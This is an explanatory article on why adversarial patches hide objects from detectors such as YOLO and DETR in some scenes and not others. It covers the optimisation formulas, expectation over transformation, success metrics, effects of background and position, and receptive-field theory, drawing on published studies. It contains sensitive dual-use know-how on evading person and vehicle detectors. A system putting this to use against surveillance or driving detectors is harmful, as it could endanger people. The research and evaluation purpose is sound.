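# Why Adversarial Patches Against Object Detectors Work in Some Scenes and Fail in Others

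## Object detectors, adversarial patches and the meanings of context

An adversarial patch is a small image region designed to make a vision model fail. An attacker computes the pattern, then pastes it into a digital picture or prints it and places it in front of a camera. The idea began with image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) traces it to a 2017 sticker that made several classifiers output "toaster" whenever it was in view. An object detector instead draws a box around each object it finds and labels every box separately, so one strong pattern does not automatically override the rest of the picture. Patches can still make detectors fail, but they do not work consistently.

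*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested a patch printed on ordinary paper in a fixed indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The patch suppressed detections of nearby objects but not of those farther away. The light was then turned up while the camera's exposure time stayed fixed. Once the image was so bright that parts of it clipped to white, the detector, YOLOv3, performed as well as it did without the patch. Dimming the light made little difference. The patch, objects and detector were the same throughout, so the patch's effect must have depended on something else about the scene.

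### How a detector turns an image into boxes

Many patch studies attack YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detectors. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, give a compact account of how it works. YOLO divides the image into a grid of S × S cells, and the network outputs B candidate boxes for each cell, or BS² in all. A 13 × 13 grid with five boxes per cell gives 845 candidates, most of which will cover nothing but background in a typical photograph. Each candidate has a position and size, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a set of class probabilities, which assume that there is an object and divide the possibilities among the known categories. The final score is a product:

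score = P(object) × P(category | object)

A box with objectness 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "dog" scores 0.72, the product of the two. The detector discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it keeps this box, whose detection margin (the score minus the threshold) is 0.22. Reducing either factor far enough removes the dog from the output. For example, lowering objectness to 0.6 reduces the score to 0.48, which is below the threshold.

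Several neighbouring candidates usually cover the same object, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box of a category and deletes other boxes of that category that overlap it too much. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a patch suppresses only the best box on an object, the next-best box takes its place, so the patch has to push every good candidate below the threshold. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this against YOLOv2 by minimising the largest score among all "person" boxes.

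Other detectors predict boxes differently. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A region proposal network suggests areas likely to contain an object, and a second network refines and classifies them. DETR predicts a set of boxes directly, using a transformer, an architecture whose layers mix information from different image locations. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that DETR needs no non-maximum suppression because its training matches each real object to one prediction. RT-DETR is a faster variant. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, found that changing the camera view weakened patches in different patterns on RT-DETR and YOLOv8. They suggest that YOLOv8 depends more on local texture and RT-DETR more on information from the whole image, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

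### Average precision

Detector accuracy is usually summarized as average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A box counts as correct if it has the right category and its IoU with the annotated box reaches a set level, often 0.5. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the AP for one category, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over categories. Usage varies. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, reserve "mAP" for an average over several IoU levels.

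A mean over categories can hide large differences between them. Lee and Kolter measured a clean mAP of 55.4% for YOLOv3 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, but the AP was 87.6% for giraffes and 10.2% for hair driers. The mAP also depends on the confidence threshold below which boxes are dropped. The 55.4% figure used a threshold of 0.001, and raising it to 0.5 cut the same detector's clean mAP to 40.9%. A patch that lowers an object's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 may therefore have little effect on an AP computed from nearly all boxes, while removing the object from the output for someone who runs the detector at 0.5.

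### Why distant pixels can change a box

The receptive field of a unit in a neural network is the part of the input image that can influence that unit's value. It grows with depth. A first-layer unit might compute its value from a block of 3 × 3 pixels. A second-layer unit that combines 3 × 3 of those units depends on 5 × 5 pixels. Each further 3 × 3 layer extends the field on every side, and each time the network halves its resolution, the amount that later layers add doubles. Saha and colleagues note that in a network as deep as YOLO, the final units' receptive fields span the whole image. A pixel in the top-left corner can therefore affect the score of a box at the bottom right.

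The older R-CNN ran its network separately on each proposed region, so pixels outside the region could not affect the result. It was slower and less accurate than YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which compute features for the whole image in a single pass. These detectors make all their predictions from those shared features, so an object's surroundings can affect its detection whether or not the designer intended it.

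An object's surroundings probably help a detector recognize it. When Saha and colleagues replaced the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with 1 × 1 filters, which do not enlarge the receptive field, mAP on clean photographs fell from 76.85% to 59.55%. As the researchers acknowledge, smaller filters also reduce the network's capacity, which may account for some of the loss.

A receptive field contains all the pixels that can influence a box, but many of them may contribute almost nothing in a given image. Its size may still matter for attacks. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage detectors, and they attribute this partly to the smaller receptive fields of Faster R-CNN's features.

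### What a patch is, and what it can aim at

Let x be an image, z the content of the patch, and m a mask that equals 1 on the pixels the patch occupies and 0 everywhere else. The patched image is

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + z ⊙ m

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term blanks out the patch area and the second fills it. The attacker looks for the content

z* = argmin over z of L(f(x′); t)

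where f is the detector, t is the output the attacker wants, and the loss L falls as the detector's output approaches t. The search starts from some initial pattern, computes how the loss would change with each patch pixel, adjusts the pixels accordingly and repeats.

Ordinary adversarial examples change every pixel in an image by an amount too small to notice. A patch changes few pixels but can give them any valid colour. In the experiments of Saha and colleagues, the patch covered 100 × 100 pixels of a 416 × 416 image, just under 6% of the area. Lee and Kolter point out that DPatch, an earlier attack on detectors, let pixel values run outside the valid colour range, so its patches could not be printed. In their tests, DPatch cut YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4% to 9.2% without this limit, but only to 39.6% when they enforced it and also varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness.

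Patch attacks differ in where the patch goes. An on-object patch overlaps the thing it is meant to hide, like the pattern on an adversarial T-shirt. An off-object patch does not touch its target and depends on large receptive fields, which let distant pixels influence a detection. Schack and colleagues call their two patches "local" and "global"; the local one must overlap its target, and the global one, used in the experiment above, can go anywhere in the scene. An on-object patch also covers part of the object, as any sticker would, so Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, compared each adversarial patch with a plain white one of the same size in the same place.

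Patches also differ in how many images the attacker optimises over. A per-image patch is optimised for a single picture, while a universal patch is optimised over many training images and judged by whether it works on new ones. Printed patches need some of this generality, because a camera never records exactly the same picture twice.

The choice of loss determines what a patch does to the detector's output. Hiding attacks remove detections of real objects. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did this by lowering objectness, which targets every object in the image at once. Saha and colleagues mainly lowered the class probability, to target one category without affecting the others. False-detection attacks make the detector report objects that are not there. Both kinds of attack lower mAP, so a drop in mAP does not necessarily mean that the detector missed real objects. A patch that causes many false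 boxes can sharply lower precision while the detector still finds every real object. Saha and colleagues therefore excluded false boxes at the patch's location from their scoring.

### Optimising for many conditions at once

A pattern optimised for one exact position, size and brightness may fail after a slight change in any of them. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the patch over random changes of the kind a camera would introduce:

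z* = argmin over z of E[ L(f(A(z, x, r)); t) ]

Here r is a randomly drawn transformation, and A applies it to the patch and pastes the result into image x. The expectation E is the average over transformations and, for a universal patch, over images. Lee and Kolter, for example, drew random rotations, sizes, positions and brightness levels.

The average in that formula explains part of the unevenness without any theory of scenes. A patch can have a low average loss and still fail on particular images or under particular transformations, because successes elsewhere offset the failures. The objective also does not reward success under conditions outside the sampled range. However, the formula does not predict which scenes will cause a patch to fail.

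### Four things called context

It is tempting to answer "it depends on the context", but the literature uses that word for several different variables. Saha and colleagues mean the image outside the object's box. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, include changes to the object's own size, angle and position within an otherwise unchanged photograph. At least four variables need separating:

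- The position of the patch: where it lies in the image, and how far it is from the target.
- Viewing conditions: the camera's distance and angle, and the lighting.
- The background and other objects: everything in the image except the target and the patch. This is context in the strict sense.
- The category of the target: whether the attacker is trying to hide a person, a train or a chair.

Background affects object detection even without an attack. Zlotnikov and colleagues cut objects out of COCO photographs and placed them on other natural backgrounds that contained no detectable objects. Across five detectors, including recent YOLO and DETR-type models, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%. If a detector would have missed an object without the patch, the miss is not evidence that the patch worked.

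In field tests these variables tend to change together. Xu and colleagues report that their printed T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 64% of video frames indoors and 47% outdoors. They attribute the difference to variations such as changing light, but going outdoors also changes the background. A later trial by Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, comes closer to separating light from background. It used a printed patch on a person and counted a detector as failing when it produced no matching box with confidence above 0.9. YOLOv3 failed in 99% of indoor frames, 80% of frames in outdoor light and 100% of frames in outdoor shade, which suggests that its results depended on light rather than on being outdoors. Faster R-CNN did not show the same pattern. It failed in 42%, 43% and 36% of frames respectively, so the patch was least effective against it in shade.

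### Candidate explanations

Researchers have several explanations for why a patch works in one scene and fails in another. The simplest is based on projected size, and is that a patch works when it occupies enough pixels in the image for its pattern to reach the detector intact. In the detection-margin explanation, a patch fails on objects whose confidence without the patch is far above the threshold, because it cannot lower the score enough. In the contextual-features explanation, a patch works by corrupting information from the surroundings that the detector would otherwise use to recognise the object. In the saliency explanation, success depends on whether the patch covers, or becomes, one of the regions that contribute most to the detector's output. In the attention explanation, which applies to transformers, a patch succeeds when the layers give its location large attention weights,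 so that its content displaces the object's in the features used to predict the box.

These accounts can all be partly true, and they sometimes imply opposite effects. Moving the camera back from a person wearing a patch shrinks the patch in the image, which should weaken the attack if projected size matters. It also shrinks the person, which may lower the detector's confidence even without the patch and so make the person easier to hide.

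## How to measure whether context changes a patch's success

How often the detector misses a patched object depends on both the patch and the difficulty of the scene, so comparing miss rates across scenes does not isolate the patch's effect.

In an invented example, a detector without a patch present finds an object in 95% of the images from scene A and 70% of those from scene B. With the patch, it finds the object in 40% and 30%. The patch therefore raises the miss rate by 55 percentage points in A, from 5% to 60%, and by 40 points in B, from 30% to 70%. Comparing only the final miss rates would make the patch look stronger in B, because the detector already missed the object more often there.

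### Objects the detector would have missed anyway

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, define attack success rate (ASR) as follows:

ASR = 1 − (real objects still detected) / (all real objects)

The score depends on which objects are counted. If it counts every object that human annotators labeled, the ones the detector misses even without a patch count as successes, so an attacker who does nothing in scene B scores 30%. Cao and colleagues instead count the objects the detector finds in the clean image, so doing nothing scores zero.

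Yuan and Zhang rendered each view of a scene with and without the patch, and they subtract one failure rate from the other:

attack gain = ASR(with patch) − ASR(without patch)

Both rates must come from the same viewing conditions. Subtracting them removes the baseline misses, but the largest possible gain still varies by scene, from 95 points in A to only 70 in B. The subtraction also compares the patch with no patch, so the gain includes any failures that a plain sticker would have caused by covering the object.

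Another way to remove the baseline misses is to score against the clean output, as Cao and colleagues do, counting only the objects that the detector finds without the patch. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) likewise defines a hiding attack's success as the share of clean detections that disappear. If every object found with the patch was also found without it, the shares in the invented example are almost equal, at 55/95 and 40/70.

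| Invented example | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without patch | 95% | 70% |
| Detected with patch | 40% | 30% |
| Raw miss rate | 60% | 70% |
| Attack gain | 55 points | 40 points |
| Share of clean detections lost | 58% | 57% |

All three measures are arithmetically sound, but which scene favours the patch depends on the measure used. Attack gain is useful for estimating how many extra misses a patch would cause at a particular site. The conditional share comes closer to measuring whether context changes the patch's power over an object, but it compares different selections of objects, because only the easier objects in a hard scene pass the first test.

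### Covering the object

To allow for covering, Pavlitskaya and colleagues built their comparison with a white patch into the success rate itself:

ASR = (1/N) Σ max(0, 1 − N_adv / N_white)

The sum runs over N images. N_adv is the number of boxes the detector reports with the adversarial patch, and N_white is the number with the white patch. If the detector reports five boxes with the white patch and one with the adversarial patch, the image contributes 0.8. An object that both patches would hide just by covering it is missing from both counts, so it adds nothing to the score.

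The formula counts boxes without matching them to objects. If a patch hides two of four people but triggers two false boxes elsewhere, the count stays at four and the ASR is zero. The cut-off at zero can also make a harmless pattern look effective. If the pattern by chance removes one of four boxes in half the images and adds one in the other half, the average count is unchanged, but the formula gives 12.5%. Each image also has equal weight, so losing one box contributes 1 in an image with a single detection and 0.1 in an image with ten. This matters when one scene is more crowded than the other.

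Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, match boxes to objects. They tested six detectors and five small vision-language models, which give a box in answer to a written request, on images that each contained one person. They first placed a grey square on the person and kept the images in which the model still located the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. Their conditional attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those images in which the model failed when the adversarial patch was put in the same place. They argue that the raw ASR overstates a patch's effect because it includes failures caused by covering the person, and that subtracting the grey square's failure rate can understate the effect when the square alone causes many failures.

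Conditional ASR again has the selection problem. On street photographs from the Waymo driving dataset, one model located the person under the grey square in only 305 of 999 images. Its conditional ASR covers only those 305, which were probably the easier ones.

White, grey and noise may not be equivalent controls, although Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no significant difference when they replaced white with other colours. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used random noise. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, included the single flat colour that did the most damage to YOLOv2, which is a stricter test of whether the optimised pattern matters.

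A patch that does not overlap an object should have little effect just by covering part of the image, and Saha and colleagues confirmed this with control patches. Plain white, random-noise and out-of-context patches in the corner of the image each changed YOLOv2's mAP by less than 0.3 points from its clean value of 76.04%. The adversarial patches, each made for a single image, reduced it to 55.42%.

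### Deciding what counts as a failure

False boxes on the patch can lower mAP even when no object disappears, so Saha and colleagues remove them before they compute AP. At each point on the precision-recall curve, precision becomes

precision = TP / (TP + FP − FP_patch)

where TP is the number of correct boxes, FP the number of false ones and FP_patch the number of false ones on the patch. Recall stays the same. False boxes elsewhere in the image still count, so a drop in this corrected mAP is still not purely a measure of missed objects. The method also depends on the patch lying away from the target. When a person wears the patch, a box on the patch is also a box on the person.

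Cao and colleagues describe how a patch may break the box around a pedestrian into several small boxes, or shrink it to the upper body. If no box reaches an IoU of 0.5, the person is scored as missed and each box as a false detection. In their examples, mAP fell almost to zero even though the detector had not completely missed anyone and a car would presumably still brake. Their stricter measure counts an image as a success only if at least one person has no overlapping box at all.

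That rule makes sense for road safety but is a poor way to compare scenes. Suppose a patch hides each person with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. By that rule, it succeeds in 20% of images with one person and 67% of images with five (1 − 0.8⁵). A busy street would therefore look like a favourable context even if the surroundings had no effect on the patch.

Counting each kind of failure separately avoids some of this. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reports disappearances, false detections and wrong labels separately. Liang and colleagues sort failures by what the model returns: nothing at all (omission), a box around the patch (substitution), or a box that matches neither the patch nor the person (displacement). For GDINO-Tiny, one of their detectors, conditional ASR was similar on photographs from the collections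 used to make the patch (63.6%) and on Waymo (62.1%), but the mix of failures changed. Omissions fell from 49.4% to 8.8% of images, while substitutions rose from 3.4% to 16.6% and displacements from 10.8% to 36.7%.

### Image sets, thresholds and seeds

Changing the patch's position can change the set of test images. Saha and colleagues kept only photographs in which no object of the target category overlapped the patch in the top-left corner. That left 205 of 240 bottle images but only 160 of 332 cat images, presumably because cats tend to fill more of the frame. A patch in the centre would exclude a different set. AP can vary a lot between small sets even without a patch. The same detector's AP for sheep was 79.90% on 73 images and 89.05% on a test set of 36. To compare positions fairly, a study should use only images that qualify for all of them.

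The confidence threshold also affects the result. Saha and colleagues used 0.005, Zlotnikov and colleagues 0.25, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues 0.5. Thys and colleagues chose 0.4 from the clean precision-recall curve and kept it for the patched images, which at least prevents anyone from choosing a threshold that makes the attack look more successful. The result also depends on the required overlap. When Liang and colleagues raised it from an IoU of 0.5 to 0.9, the conditional ASR for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6% with the same patch and images.

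Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, largely avoid the threshold by measuring how far each score falls. They run the detector on the patched image with a threshold near zero and pair each original detection with the highest-scoring box that still overlaps it sufficiently. Their measure is the average of

(s − s′) / s

where s and s′ are the objectness scores before and after. In one of their photographs, printed strips on the ground around a car reduced its objectness from 0.914 to 0.288, a loss of about 68%.

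Training a patch also involves chance. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained ten patches with identical settings and different random seeds. Within the last five epochs (passes through the training data) of a single run, the ASR varied by up to 2.15%. Even after averaging over those five epochs, the runs differed by up to 3.75%. A gap of three points between two patches, each trained once for a different scene, could be due to chance. If the same patch is used in both scenes, training noise can't explain the gap, but the result may be peculiar to that patch. Repeating the comparison with several independently trained patches would resolve both uncertainties.

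Differences between studies are even harder to interpret. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that inconsistent parameters, attack methods and patch placements prevent fair comparison, and they standardise all three in their benchmark. If a patch succeeds in one laboratory's street scenes and fails in another's offices, that is very little evidence that the scene caused the difference.

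### A constant effect can look like a context effect

Even with all these controls, success can vary by scene when the patch does exactly the same thing everywhere. To see how, it helps to convert confidence p into a logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A confidence of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and equal steps in logit produce smaller and smaller changes in p as p approaches 0 or 1. The detection-margin explanation, in its simplest form, is that a patch subtracts a constant δ from the logit of every object:

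logit(p_patched) = logit(p_clean) − δ

Take δ = 3 and three objects with different clean confidences.

| Clean confidence | Clean logit | Logit with patch | Confidence with patch | Detected at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.60 | 0.83 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | −0.06 | 0.49 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | −2.15 | 0.10 | No |

Only the first object is still detected. The patch had the same effect on all three, but if they came from different scenes, we could easily conclude that the first scene protects against the patch. With the threshold lowered to 0.25, the second object would also be detected. The measure used by Du and colleagues, the relative loss of confidence, does not solve this because it also differs between the objects, at 16%, 49% and 85%.

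This makes the constant shift a good null hypothesis, the default explanation to keep unless the data contradict it. Poor light, distance or an unusual background could raise a patch's success rate simply by lowering the clean confidence. Under the null hypothesis, objects with equal clean logits should have equal drops in logit in every scene. As a first check, a researcher can use existing photographs to group objects by clean logit and compare the drops within each group.

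The test should use the logit of whichever factor the patch was optimised to lower, objectness or class probability. A YOLO score is the product of the two, and a constant shift in the logit of one factor does not produce a constant shift in the logit of the product.

### Swapping the background

Grouping objects by clean logit still compares different objects. A stronger test holds the object, the patch and their positions fixed and changes only the background. Each object appears on every background twice, once with the adversarial patch and once with a plain patch of the same size. Writing ℓ for the object's logit, the quantity of interest for backgrounds A and B is

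D = [ℓ(B, adversarial) − ℓ(B, plain)] − [ℓ(A, adversarial) − ℓ(A, plain)]

D is the patch-by-background interaction. If the patch subtracts the same amount from the logit on both backgrounds, D is zero, even if the object is harder to detect on B. In another invented example, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.49 on background A and from 0.70 to 0.40 on B. The logit falls by 3.0 on A and by about 1.25 on B, so D is about +1.75 and the patch is weaker on B. One such result would prove little, because neural networks are not linear and some interaction is almost inevitable. The useful finding would be a large interaction that recurs across many objects and several independently trained patches.

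Researchers have already worked out much of the method, though without patches. The most thorough example is the background swap by Zlotnikov and colleagues, which took 1,079 photographs with a single object and gave each object 30 backgrounds, for 32,370 composites. To choose the backgrounds, they scored how well each object category o fits each type of place p with normalised pointwise mutual information:

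NPMI(o, p) = log[P(o, p) / (P(o)P(p))] / −log P(o, p)

The score is 0 if the object appears in such places as often as expected by chance, positive if it appears more often, and negative if it appears less often. The researchers estimated it from about 1.8 million photographs of places. Pizza scores +0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

Cutting and pasting leaves traces that a detector might react to. Zlotnikov and colleagues trimmed and softened the edge of each cut-out, adjusted the object's brightness by up to 15% to match the new background, and blurred the object slightly. They then repeated the experiment with five levels of blending, from a raw paste to heavy smoothing, and found the same overall pattern. In a patch experiment, these steps would be a confounder, because blurring could weaken the patch and matching its brightness to each background would make it differ from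 one background to the next. The experimenter should therefore blend the object before adding the patch.

Their results also show that how unusual a background is doesn't fully explain how hard an object is to detect. They measured how often the detector produced any box with an IoU of at least 0.5 on the object, even at very low confidence. Compared with the original photographs, this rate fell by 22.5% on the least compatible fifth of backgrounds, 3.6% on the middle fifth and 9.9% on the most compatible fifth. A patch study with only one typical and one strange background could miss this pattern.

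A smaller experiment found much less dependence on background. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) took 44 photographs in which a detector had found a seal and placed each seal in 15 environments. The detector missed the seal in 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%), mostly in a few settings. It missed 31.8% of seals on beaches, 18.2% among rocks and virtually none in offices or cities. Sand, rocks or snow sometimes covered the animal's features, so some misses were due to occlusion rather than context. *ObjectCompose* (2024) preserves the object and either generates a new background from a text description or alters the existing background's colour and texture. None of these three experiments varies both the background and the presence of an adversarial patch, so none measures D.

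A logit test has to account for objects that lose their boxes when the background changes. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that when an object kept a matching box, the box's confidence fell by only 3.3% on average on the least compatible backgrounds. They conclude that context mostly prevents the detector from forming a candidate box and has little effect on its confidence. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average leaves out every object that lost its box, and "no box" in their analysis includes boxes with confidence below 0.01. But they also found few objects with intermediate scores, which suggests that a new background has little effect on most objects and a drastic effect on a minority. A logit test that dropped the objects without boxes would therefore discard the cases in which context mattered most. With a detector such as YOLO, which computes a score for every candidate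 position, the experimenter can avoid this by reading the raw scores at the object's location before the detector discards any boxes.

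## Where the patch sits in the image and how far it is from the object

Moving a patch changes its position in the frame and its distance from the object. It can also take the patch away from the positions the attacker optimised it for, which had a large effect in the clearest experiment on a detector.

### Training at one position or at many

Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained universal patches of 100 × 100 pixels against YOLOv3, using 10,000 COCO photographs at a resolution of 416 × 416. A patch trained only at the centre of the image reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% in that position, measured against a white patch in the same place. When they moved it by as little as one pixel, the ASR fell to about 18%. Part of that 18% may be noise, which their formula can count as success.

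A patch trained at random positions across the image, with one position per training batch, reached 72.1%. Choosing a new position for every image raised this to 73.5%, but the 1.4-point gain is smaller than the 3.75-point spread between random seeds, so it may be due to chance. A compromise, in which the patch moved within a central window that grew during training, reached 68.3%.

The training objective explains most of this. If the patch never moves during training, the loss doesn't measure how it performs even one pixel away, so the optimisation can settle on fine detail that works only in that exact position. Random placement, as in EOT, averages the loss over many positions, which penalises such detail. The resulting patch works almost anywhere but is about 23 points weaker than the fixed patch at its best.

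Lee and Kolter also trained their patch at random positions, and they varied its size from 80 to 120 pixels. When they pasted it at random locations in the COCO validation images, YOLOv3's mAP fell from 55.4% to 13.8%. Training at random positions was not enough by itself, because a DPatch trained with the same random changes only lowered mAP to 39.6%. Lee and Kolter suspect that the loss was responsible. DPatch is trained to make the detector output a single box on the patch itself, so the grid cell containing the patch dominates the loss. The loss can fall once the detector finds the patch, even if it still finds everything else. In Lee and Kolter's loss, every cell that overlaps a real object contributes, so training favours patches that suppress detections elsewhere in the image. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the results.

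### How far the effect reaches

Lee and Kolter describe their printed patch as "somewhat invariant to location". It had less effect on objects farther away. At the side of the camera's view, it had to be larger to suppress distant objects, and it failed on those that YOLOv3 detected with enough confidence. The detection-margin explanation predicts this last failure.

Schack and colleagues measured how a patch's effect declines with distance. They pasted Lee and Kolter's patch digitally at many positions in a photograph of their indoor scene and recorded YOLOv3's confidence in the tennis racket. The patch suppressed the racket from nearby positions, but the confidence had recovered once the gap between the edges of the patch and the racket's box reached about 400 pixels. If these are pixels of the camera's 1280 × 720 frame, the gap is just under a third of the frame's width and a little more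 than the width of the patch, which by default took up a quarter of the frame.

Schack and colleagues note that the radius depends on the size of the patch, the resolution of the scene and the object, so the 400 pixels should not be treated as a constant. They measured it in one room for one object, a racket, which was unusually hard to hide and often needed larger and closer patches. A cup might have stayed hidden with the patch farther away.

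The sweep also changed the patch's distance from the racket and its position in the frame at the same time, sometimes bringing it closer to an edge. Moving the racket and patch together would show the effect of position at a constant distance. Moving only the racket would show the effect of distance, as long as the detector's confidence in the racket without the patch was measured at each place.

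### Why influence fades with distance

A patch 400 pixels away is still inside the receptive fields that determine the racket's score, but the pixels in a receptive field do not have equal influence. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence as the partial derivative of a unit's output with respect to that pixel, or how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They found that influence is concentrated at the centre of the field and falls off roughly as a normal distribution.

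The reason is that central pixels have more routes to the output. Take a one-dimensional network in which every layer adds up three neighbouring values. After one layer, a unit depends on three pixels, with one path from each. After two layers, it depends on five pixels, and the numbers of paths are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. After three layers, there are seven pixels with 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. If all the weights are equal, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of paths, and the curve approaches a bell shape for the same reason that the total of many dice does. For n layers with filters k pixels wide and no downsampling,

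full width of the receptive field = n(k − 1) + 1

standard deviation of influence = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

With 20 layers of width 3, the theoretical receptive field is 41 pixels wide and the standard deviation of the influence is about 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence comes from the central 15 pixels. With 80 layers, the theoretical field grows to 161 pixels, but the region that supplies 95% of the influence only doubles, to about 29 pixels. Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. Its share of the theoretical field shrinks as the network gets deeper.

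Real detectors differ from this model. Luo and colleagues found that downsampling enlarges the effective field, that skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) shrink it, and that it grows during training. A more basic difficulty in applying the result to patches is that a derivative describes the response to a tiny change in an ordinary image, whereas a patch is a large change that the attacker designs to exploit whatever paths exist through the network. The effective receptive field gives good reason to expect a patch's effect to weaken gradually with distance, but it doesn't predict where the effect will end.

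The theoretical field does set a hard limit. *DetectorGuard*, a defence against hiding attacks, draws on a formula for this limit. As *DetectorGuard* (2021) explains, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features along each side of a feature map, where r is the width of the receptive field, s is the spacing between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-pixel patch with r = 33 and s = 8 can affect 8 features in a row. If r = 400, the limit is 54, which is more than the 52 features that fit across a 416-pixel image. In the second network the patch can affect every feature from the middle of the image, and only its strength limits it.

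In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) tested the link between receptive fields and distant attacks on segmentation networks, which assign a category to every pixel. They altered small regions away from the cars and pedestrians they wanted the networks to mislabel. The changes barely affected FCN, an early design with limited context, but strongly affected three networks designed to use more of the image. All four used the same feature extractor, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. However, the alterations were faint noise, not an opaque patch.

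In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a 150 × 150 adversarial patch in the bottom-right corner and measured how much each network's output overlapped with the false labels they wanted it to produce. The overlap was 5.9% for a convolutional network with a narrow effective receptive field, 29.3% for a transformer with local attention and a medium field, and 74.6% for a transformer with global attention, whose field covered nearly the whole image. The receptive-field account predicts this ordering, but the networks also differ in whether and how they use attention. Yuan and colleagues attribute the vulnerability mainly to attention, so their experiment does not show that field width alone matters.

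### Alignment with the network's grid

Downsampling might explain why Pavlitskaya and colleagues' patch lost 77 points after a shift of one pixel, which a gradual decline with distance cannot. If a layer keeps every second pixel of an image with black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, it might keep only the black pixels. If the stripes then move by one pixel, it keeps only the white ones. A detector repeats this kind of reduction several times. YOLOv3's coarsest grid has one cell for every 32 × 32 pixels, so a shift of one pixel can change how a finely detailed pattern lines up with the grid at every stage. A shift of exactly 32 pixels would restore the original alignment.

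Detectors are sensitive to small shifts even without patches. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) moved whole COCO images by at most one pixel in each direction. For each image, they selected the shift that most helped or most harmed the overall AP. The gap between the best and worst overall AP was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. These gaps are extremes, and an average one-pixel shift would change AP much less. Blurring the features before each downsampling step reduced the gap for Faster R-CNN to 4.6 points, which suggests that downsampling is one cause among several.

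The best test with patches used image classifiers. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared ResNets, which are convolutional networks, with DeiT, a vision transformer that divides its input into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. They made each patch for a single image, placed it to cover exactly one of these squares, and then shifted it. The table gives the percentage of images that each model misclassified after a shift along one axis.

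| Model | 1 pixel | 16 pixels | 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 2.5% | 29.2% | 18.2% |
| DeiT-small | 0.3% | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| ResNet18 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| ResNet50 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Alignment matters for DeiT. A patch moved by 16 pixels was far more successful than one moved by a single pixel, because it again filled exactly one square. Distance also mattered, as the patch was less successful when moved by 32 pixels than by 16. *Patch-Fool* (2022) likewise found that a pattern made for the central square worked better on neighbouring squares than on distant ones.

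The ResNet results do not fit the alignment explanation. These networks reduce the image by a factor of 32, so a 32-pixel shift should restore the alignment, yet the patches still failed almost every time, probably because they depended on the image content around their original position. That can't explain the collapse of Pavlitskaya and colleagues' fixed patch, which had to work on thousands of different photographs. Its position relative to the frame and the grid stayed constant during training, and a one-pixel shift hardly changes its position in the frame, so grid alignment is a plausible cause. This could be tested by shifting the patch by 1, 8, 16 and 32 pixels and checking whether its ASR recovers. The reported mean of 18.2% for fixed-position patches can't show such a recovery, even if it covers the whole image, because only one position in 1,024 has the original alignment in both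 directions.

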